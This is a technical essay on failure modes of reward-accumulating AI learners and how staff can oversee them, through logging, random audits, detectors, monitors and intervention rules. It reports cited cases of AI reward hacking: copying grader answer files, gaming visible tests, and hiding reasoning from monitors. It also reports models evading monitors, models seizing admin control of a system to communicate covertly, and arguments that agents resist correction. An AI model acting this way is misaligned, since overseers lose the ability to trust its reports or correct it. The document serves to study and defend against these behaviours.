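Suppose the program multiplies every goal's credit by 0.99 at each step before it adds the new reward. A reward then loses half its weight in 69 steps, and less than 1% of it remains after 500. In the example with a useful goal A, which gives a reward of 1.0, and a self-serving goal B, which gives 1.2, the total credit also stops growing. It levels off between 100 and 120, where the 1% lost at each step equals the average reward gained.

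Decay mainly helps the learner recover from its past. Suppose there is no write gate, and staff notice the problem when B already gets 90% of the choices. They set B's reward to zero. Without decay, B has 5.31 million in credit by then, and A needs about 16 million more steps to catch up, compared with about 145 with decay.

The drawback is that B reaches 90% much sooner. Decay shrinks both credits by the same percentage, so it doesn't alter the ratio between them. Only new rewards do that, and on average

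ln(C_B/C_A) grows by (1.2 − 1.0)/(C_A + C_B) per step.

B gets 90% of the choices when this logarithm reaches ln 9, or about 2.2. Without decay, the sum of the credits climbs into the millions and the growth slows to almost nothing, so the takeover needs about 5 million steps. With decay, the sum never exceeds 120, and the takeover needs only about 1,080.

Decay also makes the outcome depend on luck over many steps instead of early luck. In Pólya's urn, the shares settle because each new reward is a smaller fraction of the total than the one before. With 1% decay, each new reward stays at about 1% of the total, so the shares of two equally good goals keep drifting until one of them, which could be either, gets all the choices. From an even start, this takes about 14,000 steps on average.

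Lock-in can still happen through the faster routes. With the write gate on, B reaches 90% in about 61 steps instead of 85, because A's credit now shrinks. A softmax selector that uses sums can still lock in, because a lead of 100 makes any other choice extremely unlikely.

Goals that matter only occasionally lose the most credit. If the recycling robot has to salt the steps once every 500 trips, it will have almost no credit left for that goal when the ice comes. But a planner that tries to enlarge its total has less reason to protect it, because a reset that erases 400 cans from the total leaves it fewer than 3 cans lower 500 time steps later.

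### Guaranteeing some exploration

A minimum exploration rate works much better alongside decay than alone. Without decay, a learner that explores on 10% of steps must run for about a thousand times as long as it already has to halve one goal's lead over an equal one. With 1% decay, the lead halves about every 690 steps, however long the learner has been running. The goals' shares still vary by chance, but mostly between 30% and 70%.

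If B pays 1.2 and A pays 1.0, B still ends up with about 77% of the choices, as it does without decay.

The write gate can undo the benefit of exploration by discarding what the learner finds. One remedy is to log every exploratory trip separately, whatever it earned, and give the selector the averages from that log. Because the program picked those goals at random, the learner's earlier preferences cannot bias the comparison. With two goals and 10% exploration, 1,000 steps give about 50 exploratory trips to each goal.

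Guaranteed exploration reduces reward only slightly. If the robot collects 15 cans per trip to the workshop and 10 per trip to the canteen, sending it to the canteen on 5% of trips lowers the average by a quarter of a can per trip. The greater risk is that the robot randomly chooses a goal that could cause harm, so a designer should guarantee exploration only among goals that are safe to try.

Some designers reward variety instead of enforcing a fixed rate. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites an experiment by Çağatan and Zhao in which language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning got stuck in locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones. A small bonus for variety did not help, and a large one destabilised training.

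### Caps and set points

A cap makes reward beyond some level worthless, and its effect depends on what the designer caps. Suppose each goal's credit stops at 100. Without a gate, B reaches the cap when A has about 68, A then catches up, and the learner eventually divides its choices equally. This removes the lock-in, but it also stops the learner from favouring a goal that is better. With the gate, A stays at 10 and B stops at 100, so B's share cannot exceed 91%. A cap of 20 would limit B's share to 67%.

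Capping the learner's overall total is worse. Once the credits add up to the limit, no goal can gain more, so the shares stay fixed at levels determined by early luck.

A more extensive change is to reward the learner for bringing a quantity back to a target, called a set point, as eating relieves hunger. Metoyer tested this on small neural networks that had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a simulated grid. Each agent had three "needs": to see new views, pick up the key and open the door. Every need started at 0.5 and slowly grew. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. At each step, the agent received extra reward equal to the fall in the drive.

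Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which cannot exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents a button that set all three needs to zero. An agent that never finished the task could earn at most 0.75, while one that pressed the button once or twice and then finished could earn at least 1.46. So the agent had no good reason to give up the task.

Even so, agents with the button learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second puzzle, the agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. Their behaviour with the button stayed close to random, and their needs stayed low. In half of the settings, they pressed the button less often than an agent acting at random would.

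In one setting, Metoyer also charged for each press:

| Condition | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Set-point reward, no button | 20 of 20 |
| Set-point reward, free button | 1 of 20 |
| Button costs 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| Button costs 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 |

The set-point reward helped as long as the agent could not satisfy it directly. The results also depended on how fast the needs grew. At a growth rate of 1/160 per step, no agent exploited the key by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it, but at 1/30, 18 of 20 did, even though this lost them reward overall. The habit did not last in the second puzzle. A cap changes which plan is best, but a learner may settle on a different one. Although these were tiny networks in toy worlds, they are enough to show that a bounded reward is not safe merely because gaming it reduces total reward.

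Language models can also stop aiming for a set point. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, managed simulated quantities in ten 100-step trials per task. They generally kept a single quantity near its target. In harder tasks they often did well at first, then began pursuing one objective without limit and usually did not recover. Their context windows were far from full, so running out of space does not explain these failures.

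A cap's effect on self-preservation depends on the planner. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is an obstacle to almost any goal, but allows that an agent that stops optimising at a threshold may never take that obstacle into account. A planner that maximises its chance of *staying* at the threshold still has reason to do so, so the designer has to limit the planner's effort as well as its reward.

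### Rewarding progress without rewarding laps

Designers often add small rewards for progress because the real reward comes late, but agents can exploit these additions. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle that received reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the closer the situation is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

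F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot is carrying cans to the depot and can circle through three places, far, middle and near, with potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The naive rule pays 1 for each move closer and nothing for moving away. With γ = 1, the two rules give:

| Move | Naive reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Far to middle | +1 | +1 |
| Middle to near | +1 | +1 |
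| Near to far | 0 | −2 |
| Whole lap | +2 | 0 |

The same cancellation works with discounting. If γ is 0.9, the corrected rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, and their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62, which is again 0. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best. They also proved that no other kind of addition guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

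Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The method therefore gives the learner a head start, and takes little work beyond choosing sensible potentials.

However, a write gate can break it. A gate that stores only single steps with positive rewards keeps the two +1s and discards the −2, so the lap again adds 2 to the total. The program should add up the rewards for the whole lap before passing the total to the gate. The proof also applies to the best policy for a learner that maximises its return, not to a selector that adds up past rewards. Even a learner that maximises its return may have difficulty finding that policy. Metoyer's set-point reward almost had this form, with the drive as a negative potential,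 and the agents still failed.

Above all, the method assumes that the task reward is right. If that reward lets the robot earn more by tipping out its sack and counting the same cans twice, the correction does not prevent it.

### Using different signals for memory and goals

In the two-goal calculation, the gate caused most of the damage, so removing reward from the gate has a large effect. If the gate stores every episode, B again needs about 5 million steps to take over, instead of 85. If it stores one in ten episodes regardless of goal, both credits grow more slowly and the takeover needs about 50 million steps.

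Surprise is one substitute, and Gorlo and colleagues provide some evidence that it selects useful memories. Their robot answered 71.1% of questions correctly without stored episodes and 79.6% with the surprising ones. Its average error in estimating when events had happened also fell, from 1.8 minutes to 1.5. Storing episodes at fixed intervals or at random made these time estimates worse than storing none. The memories increased the number of tokens (the small units of text or image data that a model processes) by 13% on average.

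But surprise can introduce a bias of its own if the selector still adds up stored rewards. Suppose two goals give the same average reward, but the gate stores 30% of the episodes for an unpredictable goal and 10% for a steady one. The unpredictable goal then gets three times as much credit per trip and accounts for 90% of choices after about 1,070 steps. The selector should therefore use a complete tally of rewards kept separately from memory. Measuring surprise in a way that ignores meaningless variation also helps. Gorlo and colleagues used features from a video model because rustling leaves would always look surprising in raw pixels.

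Verified usefulness is closer to what the designer wants from a memory, but someone has to check later whether the memory helped, and some useful memories will not help for months.

Designers can have an agent take its goals from a list that people control instead of choosing them freely. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes giving each agent a signed goal contract. The agent may suggest changes to itself, but its owner controls the goals, and the agent cannot edit its permissions, its evaluator's rules or the shutdown mechanism. The paper presents a design without an implementation, so it offers no evidence of how well this would work.

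A list of permitted goals would have kept the robot from adopting "tidying its files" after an accidental edit gave that goal 1,000 credits. Staff could also require the robot to choose each permitted goal between 30% and 70% of the time, which prevents lock-in however many credits each goal has. But they would have to know in advance roughly how the robot should spend its time, and keep the list up to date. The list cannot stop the robot from pursuing a permitted goal through an exploit.

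### Judging the future by the present reward

Those changes mostly affect what the learner accumulates. To remove a planner's reason to tamper, the designer has to change how it evaluates its plans. An ordinary planner at step k tries to maximise

R_{k+1}(S_{k+1}) + R_{k+2}(S_{k+2}) + …,

where S is the state of the world and each reward is computed by whatever function R is in place at the time. Rewriting the function is one way to make this sum larger. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative that they trace to Schmidhuber, in which the planner scores every future state with the function it has now:

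R_k(S_{k+1}) + R_k(S_{k+2}) + …

A generous new function no longer makes a plan look better. But this can leave the planner with a wish to protect the present function. Suppose staff intend to stop paying the robot for cans tomorrow and pay it for bottles instead. By today's rule, a trip that collects 10 cans is worth 10 and a trip that collects bottles is worth nothing. The robot can block the change with an effort worth one can. Its estimate of tomorrow's trip depends on what it assumes about its own later behaviour:

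| What the planner assumes | Change goes ahead | Robot blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| It will follow whatever rule is then in force | 0 | 9 |
| It will go on following today's rule | 10 | 9 |

A planner that makes the accurate assumption has a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues show that a planner that makes the false assumption has no such reason if the reward function meets two conditions. It must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the learner's actions, and it must score the state of the world rather than the reward function itself.

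A drawback of the false assumption is that such a planner won't protect its reward function from accidents either. The training method may also determine whether a learner accounts for future changes, even if nobody chose this deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common method, may naturally ignore these changes, while some versions of SARSA, a related method, may take them into account.

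A running total can defeat this approach. If today's rule is "a larger stored total is better", the robot can raise its score under that rule by editing the total. The reward function therefore has to score the cans the robot expects to collect rather than the count it expects to see. The selector is another problem, because the record then steers later goals and is no longer private. The change also doesn't stop the robot from showing the counter a fake can. Everitt and colleagues would add a reward based on the learner's beliefs about the world, which requires a reward function that can interpret those beliefs correctly. They give proofs and grid examples, and leave practical algorithms to future work.

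### Asking about actions the learner did not take

Another approach is to collect approval for actions other than the one the learner takes, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose the robot collects cans half the time and otherwise edits the approval record so that its next entry reads 1,000. A supervisor would give collecting a 1 and editing a 0. If the supervisor rates the action the robot has just taken, the record shows 1 for collecting and 1,000 for editing, so training teaches the robot to edit.

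Suppose instead that the program asks about an action drawn independently of what the robot does. When the robot edits the record, the 1,000 goes to whichever action the question was about, so both actions gain equally on average. When the robot collects cans, the supervisor's honest answer is recorded unchanged. Collecting then averages 500.5 and editing 500, so training favours collecting.

That advantage is tiny compared with the false scores, and the program might need millions of ratings to detect it. Capping the record at 1 makes the method far more practical, because collecting then averages 1 and editing averages 0.5. The method fails if the tampering depends on the question, for example if the robot can write a high score only for "edit". The program should also keep these ratings out of the running total, since the robot did not earn them.

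The supervisor has to judge an action without seeing its results. Silver and Sutton (2025) call this prejudgement in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* and argue that it caps performance, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters underestimate.

### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton prefer rewards based on measurable results, with users deciding which results count. Their agents would learn continuously for months or years, much like the learner considered here. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent maximises that reward, while a slower process uses feedback on the user's satisfaction to adjust the network so that the feedback improves.

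Their main safety argument is that people can correct mistakes along the way. If an agent began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise each other's targets when someone games a target, and concede there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

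In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes thinks the plan would fail with sufficiently capable agents. The fitness agent could earn more reward by forcing its user to exercise, or by strapping the step tracker to a paint shaker. Today, a developer who sees this turns the agent off, changes the reward and tries again. Byrnes accepts that this works and will keep working for a while. But he argues that an agent that plans well enough will treat the developer's intervention as another obstacle, and may hide its aims until nobody can intervene.

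The change may also conflict with what the agent already values. Byrnes notes that some alcoholics alter their own reward to fit their other aims by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. An agent could likewise alter the reward function its user is trying to adjust. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that such failures will become more serious in future systems because their reward functions are written in code rather than natural language.

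Which side is right depends on whether people correct the system while they still can. Silver and Sutton's argument is stronger if people can see and reverse the system's mistakes, but Byrnes's is stronger if the system can foresee a correction and prevent it. Neither side tests this. Byrnes also limits the objection to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, so it applies less directly to a learner built on a language model, which gets much of its behaviour from human text.

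Adjusting the reward of a reward-accumulating learner can also fail even if the learner never resists, because the adjustment does not change the credits already in the record. Suppose the gate from the two-goal example is on, B has just reached 90% of choices, and users now correct B's reward from 1.2 to 0. The average stored reward is about 1.15, so the gate rejects new episodes of both B, now worth 0, and A, worth 1.0. Nothing enters memory again, and the learner keeps choosing B 90% of the time. Decay does not help, because it shrinks both credits equally. Staff have to recalculate the old rewards under the new rule, which they can do only if the record shows what happened in each episode as well as what it earned.

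The learner can now influence the user as well. Everitt and colleagues suggest using the reward function that the user would have chosen if the learner had followed a fixed, safe policy. The learner then gains nothing by pressuring the user, though it might still pry for information. This approach takes a lot of computation, and the learner may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

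The table shows how each change affects the four main problems. No change addresses all four, and several work only in combination.

| Change | Lock-in | Exploits | Tampering | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of old credit | Weakens old leads, but needs exploration | Better-paid exploits win sooner | A single false entry fades | A planner that seeks a larger total loses less in a reset |
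| Minimum exploration | Helps if the gate keeps the results | No help | No help | No help |
| Caps and set points | A cap on each goal helps; an overall cap can freeze the shares | Limit the gain, but a learner may still settle for one | Limit the gain from an edit | Help only if the planner stops at "enough" |
| Potential-based shaping | No help | Removes those that progress rewards create | No help | No help |
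| Separate signals and a fixed goal list | Slows it greatly; limits on shares prevent it | The gate stops favouring them, but they remain possible | Edits cannot add goals to the list | Rules it out as a goal, but not as a means |
| Present reward function, ignoring later changes | No help | No help | Removes the reason to rewrite the function, under the two conditions | Removes the reason to resist a new reward, but not a shutdown |
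| Decoupled approval | No help | Discourages those the supervisor recognises | Training stops favouring it, if it does not depend on the question | No help |
| User-adjusted reward | Helps only if staff recalculate old credits | Corrects those that users notice | Makes the user a target | May give the learner a reason to resist |

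## Overseeing a learner in operation

A design can pass every test before release and still go wrong later, because the learner's memory and credits keep changing as it works. While the system runs, staff therefore need to keep a log, regularly check it for warning signs, audit a random sample of claimed successes, and step in when something looks wrong.

### What to log

The log should record:

- every reward, with the process that issued it and the evidence it used;
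- every decision by the write gate, including refusals, with the threshold and a full copy of the episode;
- every choice of goal, with the credits of all the goals at that moment;
- every action that reads or changes the reward record, and who or what took it.

Copies of refused episodes matter because they may be the only record of what the learner did not store in memory. Staff need every goal's credit because a goal's chance of selection also depends on the other goals' credits.

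The log should cover what the learner did as well as what it achieved. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks and logged every command, file read and file write. One task required OpenAI's o3 to search a large file for certain ID numbers, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. It found a file of precomputed answers, meant only for the grader, and copied them in two steps. The answer was correct, so only the record of the file read revealed the shortcut. Thaman scores correctness and exploits separately for this reason.

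To keep the learner from editing the log or switching it off, the logging program should run outside the learner's process, under a different account. The program can also make later changes detectable by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the program should regularly copy the latest one to a separate machine.

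Staff can then add up the logged rewards and compare the sum with the growth in the stored total. If the log contains 5,350 in rewards but the total has grown by 6,350, something has added 1,000 without going through the reward code. The same check works for each goal's credit, after allowing for any decay or cap. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M, which would require a similar record of its routing decisions.

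### Four warning signs

Four patterns in the log deserve attention:

- reward rises while verified outcomes stay flat;
- the learner pursues fewer goals;
- the gate refuses mostly cautious or corrective episodes;
- more actions touch the reward record.

Suppose the recycling robot earns 1 for every can its counter registers, and a caretaker weighs the sacks to estimate how many cans it delivered. It makes 100 trips a week. On 20 of them, it slows down for safety or corrects an earlier mistake. An invented log gives these weekly figures:

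| Week | Reward earned | Cans by weight | Trips to canteen | Cautious or corrective trips refused | Other trips refused | Actions touching the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 980 | 40 | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,150 | 990 | 52 | 9 of 20 | 22 of 80 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 970 | 71 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 3 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 985 | 88 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 80 | 9 |

A running total rises even in a healthy learner, so staff should compare each week's gain with the verified outcome. Here the reward exceeds the weight-based estimate by 2% in the first week and 83% in the fourth. At first the gate refused cautious or corrective trips as often as others, but by the fourth week it refused 90% of them and 22.5% of the rest.

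Each sign could have an innocent cause:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, weight does not | The canteen has switched to thinner cans | Count the cans in a few sacks by hand |
| Fewer goals | The workshop is closed for repairs | Ask staff, and compare verified cans per trip for each goal |
| More cautious or corrective trips refused | These trips are near-copies of ones already stored | Compare refusal rates for equally novel trips |
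| More actions touch the record | A new backup program reads the file | See which account acted, and whether it read or wrote |

Staff should also check whether one explanation fits several signs. A closed workshop would explain why the robot goes to the canteen more often, but not why reward and weight have diverged. If most of that gap comes from canteen trips, an exploit there could explain the first three signs. Staff can then run the memory-wipe and display tests on a copy of the learner.

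The comparison in the first sign is useful only if the verified outcome comes from outside the learner. In an experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would bring an improvement. An outside measurement showed that 56% of the changes made no difference or made things worse. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a more formal version of this sign, the verifier–deployment gap, in which an agent's results on its own tests stay high while its performance on a hidden evaluation is low, falling or unable to recover.

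### Auditing a random sample

Weighing every sack is cheap, but many outcomes are too expensive to verify every time. Staff can instead check a random sample of claimed successes. If a share f of the claims is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f),

rounded up. If 2% of the claims are false, staff need to check 149.

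| Share of claims that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that a check always recognises a false claim. If checks miss one false claim in five, a rate of 2% looks like 1.6%, and staff need 186 checks. A clean sample also does not prove that every claim is true. If 1% of the claims were false, 149 checks would still find nothing 22% of the time. A rare but dangerous exploit needs a different kind of safeguard, because staff will not check 3,000 claims to find it.

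Staff should sample the trips for each goal separately. If the robot chooses a goal on only 1% of its trips, a random sample of 149 trips will probably include just one or two with that goal.

Audits also have to be unpredictable. DeChant warns that an agent with episodic memory could learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and so evade them. If the caretaker only checks Friday's trips, a robot that reports those trips accurately will pass every check, however large the sample. Staff should choose which claims to check after the learner has submitted them, using random numbers generated outside its system, and keep the audits out of its memory.

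Audit results should also stay out of the running total. If passing an audit earned credit, the selector would favour goals that do well in audits, whether because the work is good or the audit is easy to pass. The audit would then be part of the reward, and staff would need another independent measure to check it.

Results can also become less reliable when staff use them to choose between versions of the learner, even if the learner never sees them. Suppose a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing a hidden audit by luck, and staff keep any change that passes. After 20 such changes, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that reusing a hidden audit across updates requires a separate argument that its results are still valid. Staff should keep some fresh checks that they don't use for these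 decisions.

When an audit finds a false success, staff should correct the fault in the scoring and recalculate every affected reward, not only the ones they checked. If they want penalties to discourage false claims, they can use a separate set of checks.

### How many false successes to expect

The right sample size depends on how common reward hacking is. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects recent evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies and warns about the dangers of advanced AI. The figures vary enormously:

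- Transluce, a research lab, examined transcripts of real coding work for agents that lied about their success or weakened monitoring. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases.
- METR, an independent evaluator, found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of one benchmark.
- Cursor, which makes coding software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at another benchmark. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out.

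These numbers measure different things. Looking up a known fix spoils a benchmark, but it may be what a user wants in ordinary work. The Transluce figure comes closest to everyday use, though it covers only the most serious cases. If the learner's rate were close to either of the other two, a few checks would expose the problem, so a reviewer can reasonably plan for 2% and then switch to the learner's own rate once they have measured it. Staff have to keep measuring that rate because it may rise if the write gate stores exploits.

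More capable models are not reliably safer or more dangerous. Rogero reports that Cursor and another study found more reward hacking in more capable models, each with one developer's models as an exception, while a third study found less. Instructions help little. In a 2025 METR test, adding "Please do not reward hack" to the prompt lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 80% to 70%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended.

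Closing off exploits works better. Thaman found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. Simple changes, such as removing the grader's files from the workspace, cut the rate by 88% without lowering task success.

### Judges, hidden tests and file checks

Automated detectors can review far more episodes than people can. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three kinds of detector in *EVILGENIE*. They gave three coding agents 154 programming problems, with a test script and test cases that the agents could read and edit. For nine problems, the tests contradicted the instructions or rejected some correct answers.

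| Detector | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge (GPT-5) | Reads the problem and the final code | Missed 2 of 12 known cases and raised 3 false alarms in 308 submissions |
| Held-out tests | Flag code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones | Flagged 14 solutions, of which 7 were reward hacking, 3 were partial shortcuts and 4 were honest |
| File-edit check | Flags any change to the test files | Flagged 6 runs, of which 5 had only deleted the files after passing |

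The judge did best, missing only two cases, both of which involved a faulty test it could not see. Held-out tests missed shortcuts that also worked on the hidden cases. They also missed agents that wrote answers into their code for so few cases that the code failed even the visible tests. The file check cannot detect answers written into the code. The only reward hacking it found was an edit that removed a time limit, although the agent's solution was correct anyway.

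Twelve cases are too few to rank the best judges. People reviewed only the submissions that a detector had flagged and a few others, so an exploit that escaped every detector would probably not appear in these figures. Thaman's automatic rules did well in a hand check of 100 runs, with 3 false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no misses among 50 unflagged ones. But no misses in 50 runs is still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6%.

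Even an accurate judge can produce many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose a learner claims 10,000 successes and 200 are false. If a judge catches five-sixths of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones, as GPT-5 did, it will raise about 167 correct alarms and 98 false ones. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found the same miss rate on more complex tasks, but false alarms on 4.6% of honest runs. At that rate, the judge would raise about 451 false alarms, and only 27% of all its alarms would be correct. Staff should use the judge to decide what to examine, and random audits to estimate what it misses.

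### Scoring agents on tasks they cannot see

Hidden tasks are more useful when they test the designer's real aim than when they add more examples of the visible test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes their earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which took this approach. Agents rewrote programs over 100 steps, keeping the versions that scored well. In one set of 43 tasks, the visible score was the speed of a small program for graphics chips, run on its own. The hidden score was the speed of training a complete AI model that used the program.

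In 73.8% of these optimisations, the visible score improved but the hidden score did not. In a second benchmark, which covers scheduling, packing and similar problems, the figure was 46.8%. On the graphics tasks, the share of tasks with visible improvement exceeded the share with real improvement by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. This resembles the first warning sign, in which reward rises while the verified outcome lags behind.

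The study calls all these cases reward hacking, but some are probably legitimate improvements with little practical value. If a program takes 2% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, which might not show up in the hidden score. The growing gap is still a good reason to keep checking a learner that improves itself, because a test at step 10 would have made it look much better.

Asking agents to review their own history for reward hacking did not reliably reduce it. When they did this after every new best score, the rate of hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the second benchmark.

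In the main *SpecBench* experiments, agents built 30 larger programs, such as databases and compilers. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the features as a user would. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts could not work together. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare. A gap between reward and outcomes may therefore come from brittle work rather than deliberate exploits, and staff have to inspect the work to tell which.

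The rule for keeping results matters because it can favour an exploit over a real solution. In one case, an agent was asked to build a compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run. It deliberately built a table instead, which recognised the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it kept the table because its visible score was higher. A write gate that sorts by reward would also favour the table over the compiler.

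This drift does not always occur. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selected successive agents by a numerical grade, then measured their reward hacking on 38 combinations of programs and training settings that were not used in the selection. Later agents hacked less often. The researchers could not tell which changes were responsible, so nobody can yet rely on this happening elsewhere.

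### Monitoring what happens inside the model

A monitor can also read a model's internal activity, the numbers that the network computes as it works. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, wanted to prepare such a monitor before the model started to misbehave. Their procedure was:

1. Another language model wrote examples of an agent using an exploit, considering one but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly.
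2. They fed these examples to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that showed almost no reward hacking, and recorded its internal activity.
3. They trained the monitor to recognise the activity that went with using an exploit, then froze it.
4. They applied it to a later version of the model that often hacked after reinforcement learning.

Among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 contained passages related to hacking, including one in which the model settled on an exploit but ran out of space before giving an answer. This is strong evidence that a monitor can remain useful after further training. It does not show that the monitor would find an unexpected exploit, because the researchers had prepared it for a failure they anticipated and counted hacked responses by searching for known patterns. They also tested only one coding model and changed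 its parameters, whereas a reward-accumulating learner may change mainly through what it retrieves from memory.

Monitors that read visible reasoning, the steps many models write out before they answer, need no access to the model's internals. But Rogero notes that using such a monitor's verdict as part of the training reward can teach a model to disguise its reasoning and continue hacking. Staff should therefore keep the verdict out of the running total, as they should with audit results. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, however, used their internal monitor to guide training, and hacking stayed near zero. Anyone who copies this needs a second detector that is not used in training, because the first no longer provides independent evidence.

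Visible reasoning may also become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. In simulated escape tests, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitors useful.

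OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect the trend to continue. Models that are better at predicting text can reason better without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that, without using a monitor, rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

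For now, a reviewer can use visible reasoning to spot an exploit but should not be reassured when it reveals none. The finding about monitors that see only actions also limits what staff can conclude from a log with nothing flagged. Verified outcomes are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on what the learner writes or on anyone recognising its method.

### Who may intervene

Staff need to settle who can act before a warning sign appears. The best arrangement will depend on the organisation, but this is a reasonable starting point:

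| Intervention | Who may order it | What has to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the learner | Anyone on duty | An immediate pause after any unexplained change to the reward record |
| Restore an earlier memory | An operator, with a colleague's approval | Credits and total restored from the same moment |
| Reset or correct the total | An operator, with a colleague's approval | A logged reason and a copy of the old record |
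| Change the write gate | The designer, with an independent reviewer's approval | A repeat of the memory tests on a copy of the learner |

More people can order a pause than any other intervention because a pause is the easiest to undo. The other interventions change what the learner will do next, so nobody whose own results depend on a high total should approve them. The learner may report a fault, but it should not be able to order, delay or cancel any of these interventions. The program that carries out a pause should run outside the learner's control.

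Staff have to restore the credits along with the memory. If they delete the robot's memories of tipping out its sack but leave the canteen's inflated credit, the selector will keep sending the robot there, where it may discover the trick again. DeChant proposes storing memories so that users can separate them from the rest of the system, which makes this restoration practical.

DeChant also suggests adding memories of undesirable actions as warnings. A warning about an exploit could backfire by showing the learner how to use it. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, two models opened the answer file every time they were told where it was. Staff should close the exploit before adding a memory that describes it.

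An incident at OpenAI shows why closing an exploit may not be enough. According to Rogero, models in training used an internal software management system to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed, more than two months after this began. OpenAI removed the models' access and fixed the flaws but continued the training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Going back to an earlier version of the models might have removed some of what they had learned, but it might not have prevented the second breach.

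### Making interventions neutral

An intervention should neither lower nor raise the learner's reward, because a learner that plans ahead has a reason to avoid interventions that lower it and to provoke those that raise it.

Suppose the robot expects 10 cans per step indefinitely and its discount factor is 0.9, so its return is 100. Staff are considering a pause of five steps:

| How the program treats the pause | Return if staff pause the robot | The robot's incentive |
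|---|---|---|
| No reward, and time keeps running | 59 | Avoid the pause |
| 12 per step as compensation | 108 | Provoke a pause |
| 10 per step as compensation | 100 | None |
| No reward, but the program does not count the paused steps | 100 | None |

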